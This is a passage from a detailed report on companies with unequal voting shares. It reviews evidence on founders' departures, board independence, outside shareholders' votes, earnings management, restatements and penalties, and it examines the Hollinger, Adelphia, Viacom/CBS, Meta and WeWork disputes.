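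The average departure rate for dual-class chief executives is a poor guide to the rate for those with a majority of the votes, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the 86% without a majority leave at the single-class rate of 7.6% a year. The overall rate would be about 7.1% if those with a majority left half as often, and about 6.5% if they never left. The actual rate was 7.0%, but it rests on only 30 departures, too few to distinguish between these possibilities. Aran and colleagues found that chief executives with more votes were less likely to leave, but the effect was not statistically significant.

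Controllers may leave by choice, so a departure does not prove that anyone could have forced them out. The chief executives of the dual-class companies owned an average of 16% of the equity at listing, so many stood to gain from handing over to a better successor. Such a handover needs the controller's consent, as it does in the theories in which separating votes from equity makes a change of leader easier.

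Aran and colleagues suggest that a controller is less protected from removal when the company is losing money and needs new finance, because investors can then demand a change of leader in return. This fits the link they found between returns and departures, and it resembles Nesch's explanation of why Swiss dual-class companies did better when they needed outside finance.

A founder can also step down as chief executive without giving up control. The study followed 31 dual-class chief executives who left without a takeover. They held an average of 36% of the votes when they left, compared with 6% for their single-class counterparts. Sixteen became chair of the board, as Logan Green did at Lyft, and another five kept some other role. By July 2025, 11 of the 31 (35%) were still executives or directors, compared with 11% of the single-class group. Four had returned as chief executive.

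These roles help explain a finding that seems to conflict with the short median tenure. According to Aran and colleagues, Cremers and colleagues reported that nearly 88% of dual-class companies with a founder in management at listing still had the founder in a leading role eight years later. That figure counts chairs and other directors as leaders. More than half the companies were sold or left the stock market before year eight, and the figure counts their founders as having stayed if they were still in place at that point.

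### The boards that would have to act

Adams and Ferreira found little sign in formal board structure that super-voting founders packed their boards with insiders. At the IPO, dual-class boards had an average of 7.4 members and single-class boards 7.6. Non-executive directors filled 77% of the seats at dual-class companies and 81% at single-class companies. The directors' average age was 55 in both groups, and they held about the same number of seats on other listed companies' boards.

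A director who is not an executive may still be the founder's old friend or former business partner, and Adams and Ferreira had no data on such ties. They describe a study by Baran and Forst of 189 dual-class companies between 2000 and 2012. It found that where insiders' share of the votes exceeded their share of the equity by more, boards were less independent, less experienced and included more employees and relatives. Adams and Ferreira caution that a friendly board may monitor better in some respects, perhaps because a chief executive tells it more.

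Boards that look similar on paper can also have very different power, because a chief executive with a majority of the votes can respond to dismissal by replacing even independent directors.

### What outside shareholders' votes reveal

Shareholders who cannot remove a leader can still vote against pay, directors or company policy. US companies must hold regular advisory votes on executive pay, and the results are a rough measure of discontent. But the totals include the controller's votes, which can make outside shareholders look more satisfied than they are.

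Morningstar analysts, writing on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, tried to separate outside shareholders' votes from insiders' votes at 2024 annual meetings. They assumed that insiders had cast their super-voting shares as the board recommended, then subtracted those votes. For example, if a company reports 90% approval and insiders cast half of all votes, all in favor, then outsiders' votes in favor make up the other 40% of the total. Since outsiders cast 50% of the total, their approval rate is 80%.

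At dual-class companies in the S&P 500, average reported approval of pay was 92.9%. Without the insiders' votes it was an estimated 85.6%, compared with 89.3% at companies with one vote per share. Opposition among outsiders was therefore about a third higher than at ordinary companies, even though total reported approval was also higher. The gap of 3.7 percentage points is modest and comes from only 15 dual-class companies. The true gap would be smaller if some insiders opposed the board or did not vote.

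Outside shareholders also get fewer chances to vote on pay. Ten S&P 500 companies held a 2024 annual meeting without a pay vote, and seven of them had dual-class shares. Controllers often prefer a vote every three years, while large fund managers want one every year. Meta will not hold another pay vote until 2028, according to the shareholder proposal in PRI's *Annual Vote Regarding Executive Pay at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*.

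The distortion is larger for shareholder proposals. Across 47 such proposals at dual-class companies, insiders' votes shifted the result by an estimated 19 percentage points. A 2024 proposal asking Meta to report on child safety received 19% of all votes but probably about 60% of those cast by outsiders. At Paramount, where the public mostly held non-voting shares, a proposal on the company's use of AI received less than 5% overall and an estimated 49% from outsiders with voting shares. US rules set minimum levels of support for resubmitting a proposal, so the low official figure could let Paramount keep a similar one off the ballot for several years.

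Director elections are also hard to interpret. Every Meta director received at least 82% of the vote in 2026, according to Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI*. If Zuckerberg cast his 61% of the votes for all of them, a director with exactly 82% would have lost at least 46% of the other votes. According to Adams and Ferreira's summary, Field and Lowry found that mutual funds were less willing to support directors at newly listed dual-class companies, especially where insiders' share of the votes most exceeded their share of the equity.

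Outside shareholders usually lose at companies with equal votes too. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) reports that about 7% of the shareholder proposals voted on that year won a majority, down from 14% in 2025. Only 0.9% of pay votes failed in 2026, according to Alliance Advisors' *2026 U.S. Post Season Report* (2026). At a company with a majority controller, however, outsiders cannot win an ordinary vote even if they all agree.

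Activists who lose a vote may still win concessions. Axios' *News Corp. vote shows why activist funds wage impossible battles* (2024) cites Elliott Management, an activist fund that challenged the drinks company Pernod Ricard in 2018 even though the Ricard family held a large part of the votes. The company later announced a share buyback and new investments. The campaign may have prompted them, but it did not change who controlled the company.

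## Fraud, misstated accounts and legal violations: the direct evidence

Researchers have seldom tested whether misconduct is more common at dual-class companies, and their results conflict. There is reason to expect more of it, because shareholders who cannot vote a controller out have to rely on auditors, regulators and courts to keep that person honest. Most tests on US companies, however, found that dual-class companies' accounts were at least as reliable as those of companies with equal voting rights. The broadest study of legal penalties found lower penalties at dual-class companies, although it counted only those with a family involved. Other results were worse for dual-class companies, especially where a founder's relatives help to run the business.

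This evidence is much weaker than the evidence on agency costs. Companies disclose executive pay and acquisitions, but people who break the law try to hide it. Researchers therefore rely on signs such as odd patterns in the accounts, corrections, fines and lawsuits, all of which can appear without fraud. A finance director may lawfully choose the more flattering of two estimates, and a company may correct an honest mistake or settle a lawsuit without admitting wrongdoing.

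### Earnings management

A company's reported profit usually differs from the cash it has received, because accountants record a sale when it happens and not when the customer pays. They call the difference accruals. Suppose a company reports a profit of $100 million but has received only $70 million in cash. Its accruals are $30 million. If similar companies normally have accruals of $22 million, the other $8 million is abnormal. It may come from earnings management, in which managers use accounting choices or the timing of spending to move profit towards a figure they want. The company may also just have had an unusual year. Much earnings management is legal, and it becomes fraud only when managers knowingly break the rules to mislead investors.

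An advantage of abnormal accruals as evidence is that researchers can calculate them for every company, including those nobody suspects. *The Quality of Earnings Information in Dual-Class Firms*, by Palas and Solomon, describes several earlier US studies, including those by Jiraporn, by Chen, and by Lobanova and colleagues. Nguyen and Xu (2010) tested the same question in *The Impact of Dual Class Structure on Earnings Management Activities*.

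| Study | Dual-class sample | Earnings management compared with single-class companies |
|---|---|---|
| Jiraporn (2005) | 145 companies, reports filed in 1993, 1995 and 1998 | More: abnormal accruals 2.6% higher on average |
| Chen (2008) | 190 companies, 1994–2006 | Less on all three measures |
| Nguyen and Xu | 1995–2006 | Less: smaller abnormal accruals, and profits that less often matched or just beat analysts' forecasts |
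| Lobanova and colleagues (2019) | 1993–2012 | Less, judging by accruals |

Chen first measured how far each company's profit differed from the expected figure. At single-class companies, the distribution of these differences had a sudden break around zero, which suggests that managers had adjusted results that would otherwise have fallen just short. Dual-class companies showed no such break. They also seemed less likely to draw on accounting reserves to reach a short-term target.

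Most of these results fit the argument that managers whose votes are secure have less reason to hide a bad quarter. Nguyen and Xu's other findings fit it too. Among dual-class companies, earnings management was slightly less common where managers had more votes, and more common where they owned more of the equity. Managers with larger stakes gain more from an inflated share price. If misleading accounts raise the value of a $1 billion company by 10%, a manager with 30% of the shares is $30 million richer on paper, while one with 5% is $5 million richer. A large stake discourages a controller from wasting the company's money, but it may also strengthen the temptation to overstate profits, at least if the controller plans to sell shares or borrow against them.

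Nguyen and Xu also followed companies that gave up unequal votes, and found that earnings management increased after the switch. This is better evidence than a comparison of companies with and without unequal votes, but the companies chose when to switch. A company preparing to sell new shares might have unified its share classes to please investors and made its profits look better for the same reason.

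The clearest contrary result comes from a doctoral thesis, *Does a dual class share ownership structure exacerbate earnings management*, which covers 220 Chinese companies listed in the United States, 50 of them dual-class. It found more earnings management at the dual-class companies. Earnings management increased with the controller's votes and decreased with the controller's equity, the reverse of Nguyen and Xu's pattern. The sample's 27,368 records average about 124 per company, so they provide much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated records would. US regulators and courts have trouble reaching executives and documents in China, and a lower expected penalty might explain why small equity stakes seemed to do more harm there, though the thesis results alone cannot confirm that.

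In *Does Wedge Size Matter?*, Palas, Solomon and colleagues (2023) concluded that a larger wedge, the gap between votes and equity, did not reduce the quality of dual-class companies' accounts. They also concluded that regulating companies differently according to their wedge would do little to improve reporting quality. By contrast, the evidence on pay, cash and acquisitions links a higher ratio of votes to equity with worse results for outside shareholders. A controller with a small stake may well take more private benefits and still report the company's profits accurately.

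### Whether accurate accounts earn investors' trust

Some researchers judge accounts by how strongly share prices respond to them. In a study that Palas and Solomon describe, Francis and colleagues compared 205 dual-class companies with single-class ones in the 1990s and found that profits and share returns were less closely linked at the dual-class companies. They inferred that investors considered those companies' accounts less credible.

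Investors might react weakly even to accounts they believe. If a company truthfully reports an extra $10 million of profit, but shareholders expect the controller to take $2 million of it, the news is worth only $8 million to them. *What values more* later compared how share prices respond to profits at dual-class and single-class companies, and found that investors in dual-class companies gave more weight to agency costs than to the quality of accruals. Lobanova and colleagues also found the weak link between profits and returns, in the same data in which accruals suggested better accounts. The share-price response is therefore stronger evidence of private benefits than of misreporting.

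Palas and Solomon tested whether past profits help predict later ones. They compared 245 dual-class companies with 2,809 single-class companies in the same industries between 2012 and 2017. They also matched dual-class companies with single-class ones of similar size, age, profitability and growth. In the matched sample, after further adjustments, each extra dollar of average quarterly earnings per share over the previous year predicted about 60 cents more in the next quarter at dual-class companies and 50 cents more at single-class ones. The gap was much smaller in the full sample, at 41 cents against 39. The matched sample showed no reliable difference in predicting earnings two years ahead.

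In another test, they used up to 58 financial ratios to forecast whether earnings per share would rise or fall in the next quarter. The forecasts were right 74% of the time for dual-class companies and 67% for single-class ones. Solomon, Palas and Baranes (2020), in *The Quality of Information Provided by Dual-Class Firms*, had already reported a similar advantage. The two studies share two researchers, so neither independently confirms the other.

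Predictable profits are also weak evidence of honesty, because a manager can make earnings smoother and easier to forecast by moving profit from good quarters to bad ones. Palas and Solomon acknowledge that earnings management can do this in the short run, so they also tested whether profits predicted later cash flows, which are harder to manipulate. Dual-class companies' profits were again the better predictor one quarter ahead, but the result in the matched sample was significant only at the 10% level, and there was no reliable difference after a year. Roughly 40% of the figures Palas and Solomon wanted were missing from companies' electronic filings, and they filled the gaps with statistical estimates.

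Their results are also hard to reconcile with other work they cite. Li and Zaiats, who studied dual-class companies worldwide, and Lobanova and colleagues, who studied them in the United States, found that information about these companies flowed less well. Analysts, for example, disagreed more and made larger errors in their forecasts. If dual-class profits were easier to predict, analysts should have done better. Perhaps the accounts are accurate but the companies explain less about their plans.

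### Corrected accounts

A restatement corrects accounts that a company has already published. It is stronger evidence of a problem than abnormal accruals, because somebody has found an actual error. Palas and Solomon were, as far as they knew, the first to compare restatements at dual-class and single-class companies. They searched SEC filings for variations of the word "restate".

| | Single-class, same industries | Single-class, matched | Dual-class |
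|---|---|---|---|
| Company-years | 12,898 | 1,482 | 1,482 |
| Company-years with a restatement | 16.2% | 17.4% | 16.3% |
| Restatement filings per company-year | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Palas and Solomon's figures barely support their conclusion that fewer dual-class companies restated their accounts. Dual-class companies restated at almost the same rate as all single-class companies in the same industries, and the gap of about one percentage point in the matched sample was at best marginally significant. There is stronger evidence that dual-class companies made fewer restatement filings in years when they restated, an average of 1.5 compared with 2.0 for single-class companies. But a single error can force a company to correct several quarterly reports, so more filings need not mean more errors. Voting structure explained less than 1% of the variation in either measure.

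A keyword search also doesn't distinguish clerical mistakes from deliberate fraud. The figures are good evidence against a large excess of detected errors at dual-class companies, but they provide little evidence about fraud. An earlier study by Larcker and colleagues is even less informative, because only 9% of its companies had dual-class shares and it counted unequal voting rights as just one of 15 takeover defences. It found no significant link between those defences and restatements.

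Palas and Solomon did not examine weaknesses in financial controls, such as allowing the same employee to approve and record a payment. A company can have such a weakness even if nobody has exploited it yet. Similar restatement rates do not show that controls were equally good, because poor controls can also prevent a company from discovering its own mistakes.

### Fines and settlements

Eugster, Kowalewski and Spiewanowski (2022), in *Internal Governance Mechanisms and Corporate Misconduct*, studied a much wider range of offences. They combined governance data on 2,844 US listed non-financial companies from 2007 to 2019 with a database of penalties from the non-profit Good Jobs First. The database covers federal agencies, the Justice Department, state attorneys general and some state regulators. They recorded 24,355 violations at 988 companies and believed theirs was the first study to relate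 internal governance to so many kinds of offence.

They did test dual-class shares, and found that companies with them had lower total penalties and fewer violations, after adjusting for size, industry, profitability, debt and several features of the board and chief executive. This surprised them, because they had expected weaker governance to lead to more violations. Both differences were statistically significant in nearly every version of the analysis, usually at the 1% level. They describe the link as positive in one passage of their discussion, but every estimate they report is negative.

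Taken at face value, the estimates imply that dual-class companies had 31–41% lower total penalties and 6–8% fewer violations, but these percentages deserve little weight. Almost two-thirds of the companies had no recorded violation, and the researchers used logarithms, which are undefined for zero. They must have adjusted the zeros in some way, and estimates of this kind can change a lot with the adjustment.

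A more serious limitation is that the dataset counts a company as dual-class only if a founder's descendants and their associates hold at least 5% of the votes and have a board seat. A technology company whose first-generation founder has super-voting shares may therefore be in the comparison group. The result applies to one kind of family company and provides little evidence about founders such as Mark Zuckerberg.

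The mix of offences matters as well.

| Type of violation | Number | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety | 14,809 | $0.2 million |
| Environment | 4,857 | $5.3 million |
| Employment | 2,453 | $3.3 million |
| Consumer protection | 1,279 | $8.1 million |
| Government contracting | 416 | $36.7 million |
| Competition | 240 | $19.9 million |
| Financial | 151 | $51.9 million |
| Healthcare | 143 | $107.1 million |

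Safety offences make up 61% of the total, and financial offences, which include accounting fraud, tax evasion and breaches of investor protection, make up 0.6%. Eugster and colleagues analysed each type of offence separately for their main governance measures, but did not report the dual-class result by type. That result could come entirely from factory safety and pollution offences, so it cannot show whether controllers deceive their own investors less often or whether the SEC brings fewer cases against them.

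Some results in the same study are good reasons not to read its associations as causal. Companies with more independent boards had more penalties, as did those with a board committee for social responsibility. Such a committee is unlikely to lead a company to break the law, and Eugster and colleagues suggest that companies in trouble set one up to limit the damage. Dual-class shares could also be linked to low penalties indirectly, for example if family companies tend to operate in safer lines of business within each broad industry.

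### Violations that nobody discovers

Restatements, fines and lawsuits record only misconduct that somebody has detected. The observed rate of misconduct is the true rate multiplied by the chance of detection, and control over a company could affect both. The following figures are invented.

| | Companies with equal votes | Companies with unequal votes |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that commit fraud | 4% | 6% |
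| Chance that somebody detects it | 40% | 25% |
| Observed fraud | 1.6% | 1.5% |

If fraud were 50% more common at companies with unequal votes but less likely to be detected there, a researcher who counted only known cases could find slightly less of it at those companies. The opposite error is also possible. If 4% of companies in both groups committed fraud, but the chance of detection was 25% at companies with equal votes and 40% at those with unequal votes, the observed rates would be 1.0% and 1.6%. Founder control would then appear to increase fraud when it made no difference.

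Small samples add to the difficulty. Suppose that 40% of frauds are detected at both kinds of company, and that the true rates are still 6% at dual-class companies and 4% at others. The expected number of known frauds among the 245 dual-class companies in Palas and Solomon's sample would be about six. If those companies committed fraud only as often as the others, it would be about four. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of two.

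Several facts suggest that control lowers the chance of detection. *Corporate governance and firm value at dual class firms*, which used 1,309 annual observations of US dual-class companies from 1996 to 2006, found fewer independent directors on their boards and nomination committees than at single-class companies. Independence fell as the wedge grew and rose after companies unified their share classes. A takeover or a new chief executive can also expose old problems, because a buyer inspects the books and a successor has little reason to protect a predecessor. Dual-class companies have fewer takeovers, and their former chief executives often stay on as chair.

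The same companies were, however, more likely than others to separate the jobs of chair and chief executive and to let shareholders call special meetings. The independence of the audit committee, which oversees the accounts, may matter more than that of the whole board. Eugster and colleagues found lower penalties where more of the audit committee's members were independent, though low penalties can reflect either good behaviour or poor detection.

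Regulators' choices also distort the record. *Not All Family Firms Are Alike* (Cumming, Hernandez and Ji, 2026) cites research showing that SEC cases depend partly on a company's distance from the regulator, its political connections and the career incentives of officials. For the same conduct, the SEC might bring fewer cases against powerful founders if they have better connections, or more if they are more famous.

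Private lawsuits have their own biases. In a securities class action, investors who bought shares during a certain period sue together for their losses, often after a sharp fall in the price. *Corporate Fraud and the Consequences of Securities Class Action Litigation* (Barko, Renneboog and Zhang, 2023) examines such suits against 2,910 US companies between 1996 and 2019. A suit is only an allegation, but investors seem able to judge its strength early. Around the filing date, share prices fell relative to the market by about 7% in cases that courts later dismissed and by 15–21% in cases that were later settled.

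Barko and colleagues tried to separate the chance that a company commits fraud from the chance that investors sue it. They used events that could draw attention to a fraud after it had begun, such as an unexpected fall in profit or a wave of suits in the same industry. Companies with more institutional investors and analysts following them were more likely to commit fraud but less likely to be sued. A simple count of lawsuits would have made fraud look less common at these companies than at others.

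*Corporate governance and firm value at dual class firms* cites earlier research that found institutional investors own less of dual-class companies. By Barko and colleagues' estimates, lower institutional ownership alone should make lawsuits more likely, even if fraud is no more common. They did not include voting rights among their predictors, so their results do not show whether super-voting control has a separate effect. Their method would suit that question better than counting lawsuits, although it assumes that the later events did not influence the decision to commit fraud.

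Barko and colleagues also found that fraud tended to follow poor results and a shortage of finance, and concluded that need was a more common motive than greed. Super-voting shares protect a founder from dismissal but do not supply the company with money, so a founder who needs investors' money to keep a struggling company alive still has a strong reason to exaggerate its prospects. Nesch saw dependence on outside finance as a reason for controllers to treat investors well, but it may also give them a reason to conceal bad news.

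### Founders, heirs and other relatives

Several studies suggest that the person in control matters as much as the amount of control. Eugster and colleagues tested whether penalties differed when the chief executive was a founder or a founder's descendant. Cumming and colleagues instead examined alerts from the system Nasdaq uses to watch for suspicious trading, for 1,772 US companies between 2007 and 2018.

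The system compares trading in each half-hour with the same half-hour over the previous 30 trading days. It raises a flag when at least three of five measures, such as volume, price change and the gap between buying and selling prices, are extremely unusual. The average company had 7.9 flags a year. Because the system applies a fixed rule, the flags avoid some of the bias in regulators' choice of cases. They may capture some insider trading, but some follow public news, and they do not identify the trader, who could be an executive, a family friend or a stranger.

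| Who runs or controls the company | Total penalties, Eugster and colleagues | Trading flags, Cumming and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Founder is chief executive | 31–36% lower | 9.5% fewer |
| Founder's descendant is chief executive | 62% higher | No reliable difference |
| Relatives serve as both executives and directors | Not tested | 21.3% more |
| Family is the largest voter with at least 20% of votes, holds executive and board posts, and spans generations | Not tested | 47.1% more |

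The penalty percentages are again read literally from estimates in logarithms, so their direction is more reliable than their size. Neither founders nor descendants differed reliably from other chief executives in the number of violations.

A common explanation for the founders' better record is that they identify with the company and care more about its reputation. Eugster and colleagues found lower penalties for founders than for other chief executives with the same share of the votes, but they also found higher penalties where the chief executive had more votes. On their figures, the two effects cancel out when a founder has about 20% of the votes. Above that level, the model predicts higher penalties than for a chief executive who is not a founder and has no votes, and most founders with super-voting control are well above it.

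This calculation assumes that each extra vote has the same effect, and probably applies the model to more voting power than most of the chief executives in the data had. Votes are also linked only to the value of penalties, with no reliable effect on the number of violations. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a good average record among founders extends to those who cannot lose a vote. Penalties in the same study were lower at family-linked dual-class companies, which points in the opposite direction, and the study does not resolve the conflict.

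The trading results have a different weakness, the small number of family companies behind them. The finding for relatives who serve as both executives and directors comes from 107 company-years. The most striking figure, 47.1% more flags, comes from 21 company-years at four companies. Neither category requires dual-class shares, since a family can hold 20% of the votes through ordinary stock. Cumming and colleagues also found larger abnormal accruals in both categories but not at founder-led companies. That makes it less likely that the flags reflect only odd trading patterns, though both results come from the same few companies.

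The difference in flags between the most tightly controlled family companies and the rest was smaller where institutional investors owned more of the shares. These investors might have monitored the families, or they might have avoided companies that looked suspicious.

The finding for founders is better supported because it covers 1,046 company-years, but it disappears when Cumming and colleagues compare each company with itself over time. That test is weak because few companies changed from a founder to another chief executive during the period. Cumming and colleagues also found that the number of flags did not rise after founders stepped down, and if anything fell. It should have risen if the founders' presence had restrained suspicious trading.

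## What happened at controlled companies where misconduct came to light

Unlike counts of penalties and restatements, court rulings and investigators' reports on individual companies can show what a controller does after somebody finds a problem, and whether directors who owe their seats to the controller can respond. In the best-documented cases, the controllers could replace directors but had much less power over lenders, auditors, regulators and judges.

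### Hollinger International

Conrad Black ran Hollinger International, a New York-listed company whose newspapers included the Chicago Sun-Times and London's Daily Telegraph. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's ruling in *Hollinger International v. Black* (2004), he controlled it through a chain of companies. He owned over 65% of a private company, Ravelston, which owned about 78% of a Canadian holding company, Hollinger Inc. Hollinger Inc. owned 30.3% of Hollinger International's equity but had 72.8% of the votes, because many of its shares carried ten votes each. Multiplying the three stakes gives Black about 15% of the equity.

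In 2000 and 2001, Hollinger International paid $15.6 million to Black and three other executives, supposedly for promises not to compete with businesses it had sold. In one case they promised not to compete with one of Hollinger International's own subsidiaries, and the agreement and cheques were backdated. The company paid another $16.55 million to Hollinger Inc., which had no operating business and so could not have competed. Black received $7.2 million. As a 15% owner, he bore only about $2.3 million of the $15.6 million cost, so his stake gave him little financial reason to refuse the money.

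Tweedy Browne, an investment firm with a large holding, wrote to the board in May 2003 to demand an investigation of more than $70 million in such payments. It also accused the existing outside directors, who had approved the payments or failed to stop them, so the board gave the inquiry to a committee of three new directors. Black had approached one of them about joining the board, and he and his managers had led the search for the other two. Even so, by late October the committee had found no proper authorisation for the $32 million paid to the executives and Hollinger Inc. According to the annual reports, the independent directors had approved the executives' payments. The auditor, KPMG, indicated it might refuse to certify the next quarterly accounts.

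In November, Black agreed to resign as chief executive, repay the money he had received and lead a search for a sale that would benefit all shareholders. The court concluded that he did so to prevent an SEC investigation. But he remained chair and kept his votes, and he broke the agreement almost at once by secretly negotiating to sell Hollinger Inc. to the Barclay brothers, British businessmen who wanted the Telegraph. The payment for control would have gone to Hollinger Inc.'s owners, and Hollinger International's other shareholders would have received nothing.

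According to the Delaware Supreme Court's ruling in *Black, et al. v. Hollinger, et al* (2005), the directors next considered a poison pill, a plan that makes it prohibitively expensive to buy control without the board's consent. Black threatened to remove all of them if they adopted it. In January 2004 they removed him as chairman and formed a new committee that excluded him, his wife and an allied director. Black then used Hollinger Inc.'s votes to rewrite the company's bylaws. Major decisions would need every director's agreement, which gave Black a veto, and the new committee would be dissolved. The committee adopted the poison pill anyway and asked the court to uphold it.

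On 26 February 2004, nine months after Tweedy Browne's letter, the Court of Chancery blocked the sale to the Barclays and struck down the new bylaws. The Supreme Court upheld that decision the next year, along with judgments of $8.7 million against Black alone and $21.2 million against him and Hollinger Inc. together, plus interest. A federal court order, which the SEC (2004) obtained with the company's consent, also protected the committee, so Black could not have ended its investigation by dismissing the directors. The order required the committee's work to continue even if control of the company changed. According to a later SEC notice, if anyone impaired the committee's authority, its counsel would take over as a court-appointed monitor.

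The courts' findings cover only part of what investigators accused Black of doing. In Hollinger International's *Report of Investigation* (2004), the committee concluded that Black, his deputy David Radler and their associates had taken more than $400 million between 1997 and 2003, equal to 95.2% of the company's adjusted net income. The committee was suing them for $1.25 billion at the time, and no court had confirmed the $400 million figure. In 2007 a jury convicted Black on four counts of fraud and obstruction of justice. Two of the convictions survived his appeals, and President Trump pardoned him in 2019.

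Hollinger Inc.'s equity stake fell from 59.9% in 1997 to 30.3% in 2002, according to the committee's figures, while its share of the votes never dropped below 70%. Critics of small-minority controllers fear this pattern, although one company's history cannot prove that the shrinking stake led to the payments.

### Adelphia

Adelphia was the sixth-largest cable television company in the United States. Its founder, John Rigas, was chair and chief executive, and his son Timothy was chief financial officer. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2002), the family held five of the nine board seats, and until June 2001 Timothy chaired the audit committee, which was supposed to check his work. The family's shares carried ten votes each. Adelphia told investors in its *Form S-3 Registration Statement* (2001) that the family could elect eight of the nine directors. By May 2002 the family owned about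 20% of the stock and had 60% of the votes, according to Next TV's *Rigases Lose Grip On Adelphia*.

Part of the fraud came directly from the family's wish to keep those votes. Adelphia spent more cash than it earned and raised billions of dollars by selling securities, which threatened to dilute the family's control. According to the Department of Justice's brief in *Rigas v. United States*, prosecutors proved at trial that the Rigases persuaded the board to sell them securities whenever the company sold similar ones to the public. The family acquired $1.6 billion of these securities between 1998 and 2002, but did not have enough cash to pay for them.

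In some of these deals, Adelphia moved debt from its own accounts to those of private companies the family owned. If the family bought $100 million of new shares this way, Adelphia's accounts would show $100 million less debt, as if the family had paid cash and the company had used it to repay a loan. But Adelphia had guaranteed the family companies' borrowing, so it still owed the bank $100 million if they did not pay, and it had received nothing for the shares. The scheme moved more than $2.8 billion of debt in total, including transfers that hid how much the family owed the company. John and Timothy Rigas also took well over $200 million from Adelphia's cash accounts, mostly to repay loans secured on the family's shares, and inflated the company's subscriber numbers and earnings.

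The Rigases were safe from dismissal but still had a reason to falsify the accounts, because accurate ones might have deterred lenders and investors.

On 27 March 2002, Adelphia disclosed more than $2 billion of debt that it had left off its balance sheet. The board had appointed a committee of independent directors that month to investigate. The SEC alleged that the Rigas family secretly took another $174 million after the disclosure to repay personal loans. In May, John Rigas resigned as chair and chief executive. According to Multichannel News' *Tow*, an executive allied with Leonard Tow, a dissident shareholder, said the resignation did nothing to resolve the board's conflicts of interest. Tow was entitled to name three directors without winning an election.

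The company ran out of money within weeks of the disclosure. Adelphia (2002) announced that it had missed $38.3 million of interest payments, that lenders had sent default notices, and that Nasdaq had suspended trading in its shares. On 23 May, eight weeks after the first disclosure, John Rigas and his three sons resigned as directors, and the board called on his son-in-law to resign too. The family also agreed to put its shares in a trust that would vote them as the independent committee directed. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Filing Details Deals by Rigases* attributed these concessions to pressure from creditors and outside directors. The family still had enough leverage to obtain $1.4 million a year for three years for John Rigas. Adelphia filed for bankruptcy in June.

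A jury convicted John and Timothy Rigas of conspiracy, securities fraud and bank fraud in 2004, but acquitted them of wire fraud. The judge sentenced John to 15 years in prison and Timothy to 20. An appeals court later reversed one bank fraud conviction and ordered new sentences. The family forfeited more than $1 billion in assets.

### Viacom and CBS

Sumner Redstone controlled both Viacom and CBS through a family company, National Amusements. He stepped down as chair of both companies in February 2016, when he was 92 and reportedly in very poor health, but National Amusements kept its votes. Later that year his side tried to remove five Viacom directors. The lead independent director sued to stop the removal, and the two sides settled.

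A shareholder also sued over Viacom's payments to Redstone from 2014 to 2016, when his condition raised doubts about what work he could do. Skadden, a law firm that represented six of the directors, reports in *Claims Challenging Payments to Former Viacom Chairman Dismissed* (2017) that the case failed because the earlier settlement had released the claims. The court therefore never decided whether the payments were a breach of duty.

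In 2018 the conflict moved to CBS. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's ruling in *CBS Corporation, et al. v. National Amusements, Inc., et al* (2018), Redstone's daughter Shari effectively controlled 79.6% of the votes through National Amusements, which owned 10.3% of the equity. She wanted CBS to merge with Viacom. A committee of five independent CBS directors decided that the merger would not benefit CBS's other shareholders. They feared that she would replace the board and force the merger through.

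The committee proposed paying every shareholder, including those with non-voting stock, a dividend of voting shares. Everyone's economic stake would stay the same, but National Amusements' share of the votes would fall from about 80% to 17%. CBS asked the court to stop National Amusements from interfering before the board voted. About an hour before the hearing, National Amusements changed the bylaws so that any dividend needed approval from 90% of the directors at two separate meetings. It had three of the 14 seats, so the other 11 directors, or 79% of the board, could not reach the threshold on their own.

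The court refused CBS's request on 17 May. It found the directors' claim plausible but thought judges could later undo any improper removal of directors or unfair merger. All the directors without ties to National Amusements then voted for the dividend (Associated Press, 2018). The dividend could not take effect without further court approval, and National Amusements could still block it under the new bylaw.

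Both sides settled on 9 September, before trial. CBS (2018) announced that the board had withdrawn the dividend and both sides would drop their lawsuits. National Amusements reversed its bylaw changes, accepted two board representatives instead of three, and promised not to propose a merger with Viacom for at least two years, according to James (2018), in *With Leslie Moonves out, Shari Redstone emerges winner in fight over control*. National Amusements kept its majority of the votes. CBS and Viacom still merged in December 2019, after committees of independent directors negotiated the terms.

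CBS's chief executive, Leslie Moonves, left at the same time as the settlement, after women accused him of sexual misconduct in the New Yorker. He denied the accusations. Fortune (2018) noted that investors had long respected him. CBS fired him after a board investigation, and in 2021 it recovered $120 million it had set aside for him, according to its lawyers, Kramer Levin (2021). Moonves had no controlling stake. In their complaint, the independent directors had accused Shari Redstone of undermining his management team and approaching possible replacements. The case is therefore a poor example of good directors resisting a bad controller. Diluting her votes in May might also have made it harder to remove Moonves, whom the board itself dismissed a few months later.

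### Meta and WeWork

Facebook, now Meta, abandoned its plan to issue non-voting shares in September 2017, about 17 months after proposing it and shortly before a shareholder lawsuit over the plan was due to go to trial. Bebchuk and Kastiel point out that Mark Zuckerberg's own majority of the votes had approved the plan, which would have reduced the stake he needed for control. Outside shareholders could not have defeated it by voting, but they could challenge it in court. Bebchuk was an expert witness in the suit. Because Facebook withdrew the plan, no court decided whether it was a breach of duty.

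A second suit, over users' privacy, took much longer. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the Federal Trade Commission's claim that it had violated a 2012 order on users' data. Shareholders alleged in a derivative suit that Zuckerberg and other directors had allowed the violations, and that the company had overpaid to protect him from personal liability. The defendants denied wrongdoing. The trial began in Delaware in July 2025, about seven years after the litigation started, and the parties settled on the second day, before Zuckerberg testified. Because they settled, the court did not decide whether he or the other directors had broken the law.

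Unlike Meta, which had plenty of cash, the office-rental company WeWork was losing money quickly when it tried to list in August 2019. Its founder, Adam Neumann, held shares with 20 votes each and could have replaced the board. But WeWork needed money from the listing and from a bank loan that depended on it, and investors disliked his voting power and his dealings with the company, such as leasing it buildings he partly owned. Although nobody had proved misconduct by Neumann, he resigned as chief executive about six weeks after the company published its plans and agreed to reduce his votes. SoftBank, a major investor, then rescued the company and took control.

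### Who had leverage over the controllers

| Dispute | What put pressure on the controller | Time to outcome | What the controller kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollinger | Court rulings, the SEC and the auditor | Nine months from the investor's letter to the injunction | Majority of votes, under court restrictions |
| Adelphia | Lenders, a cash shortage and the independent directors | Eight weeks from disclosure to the loss of control | Shares, but not the power to vote them |
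| CBS dilution plan | A lawsuit and an approaching trial | Four months from suit to settlement | Majority of votes |
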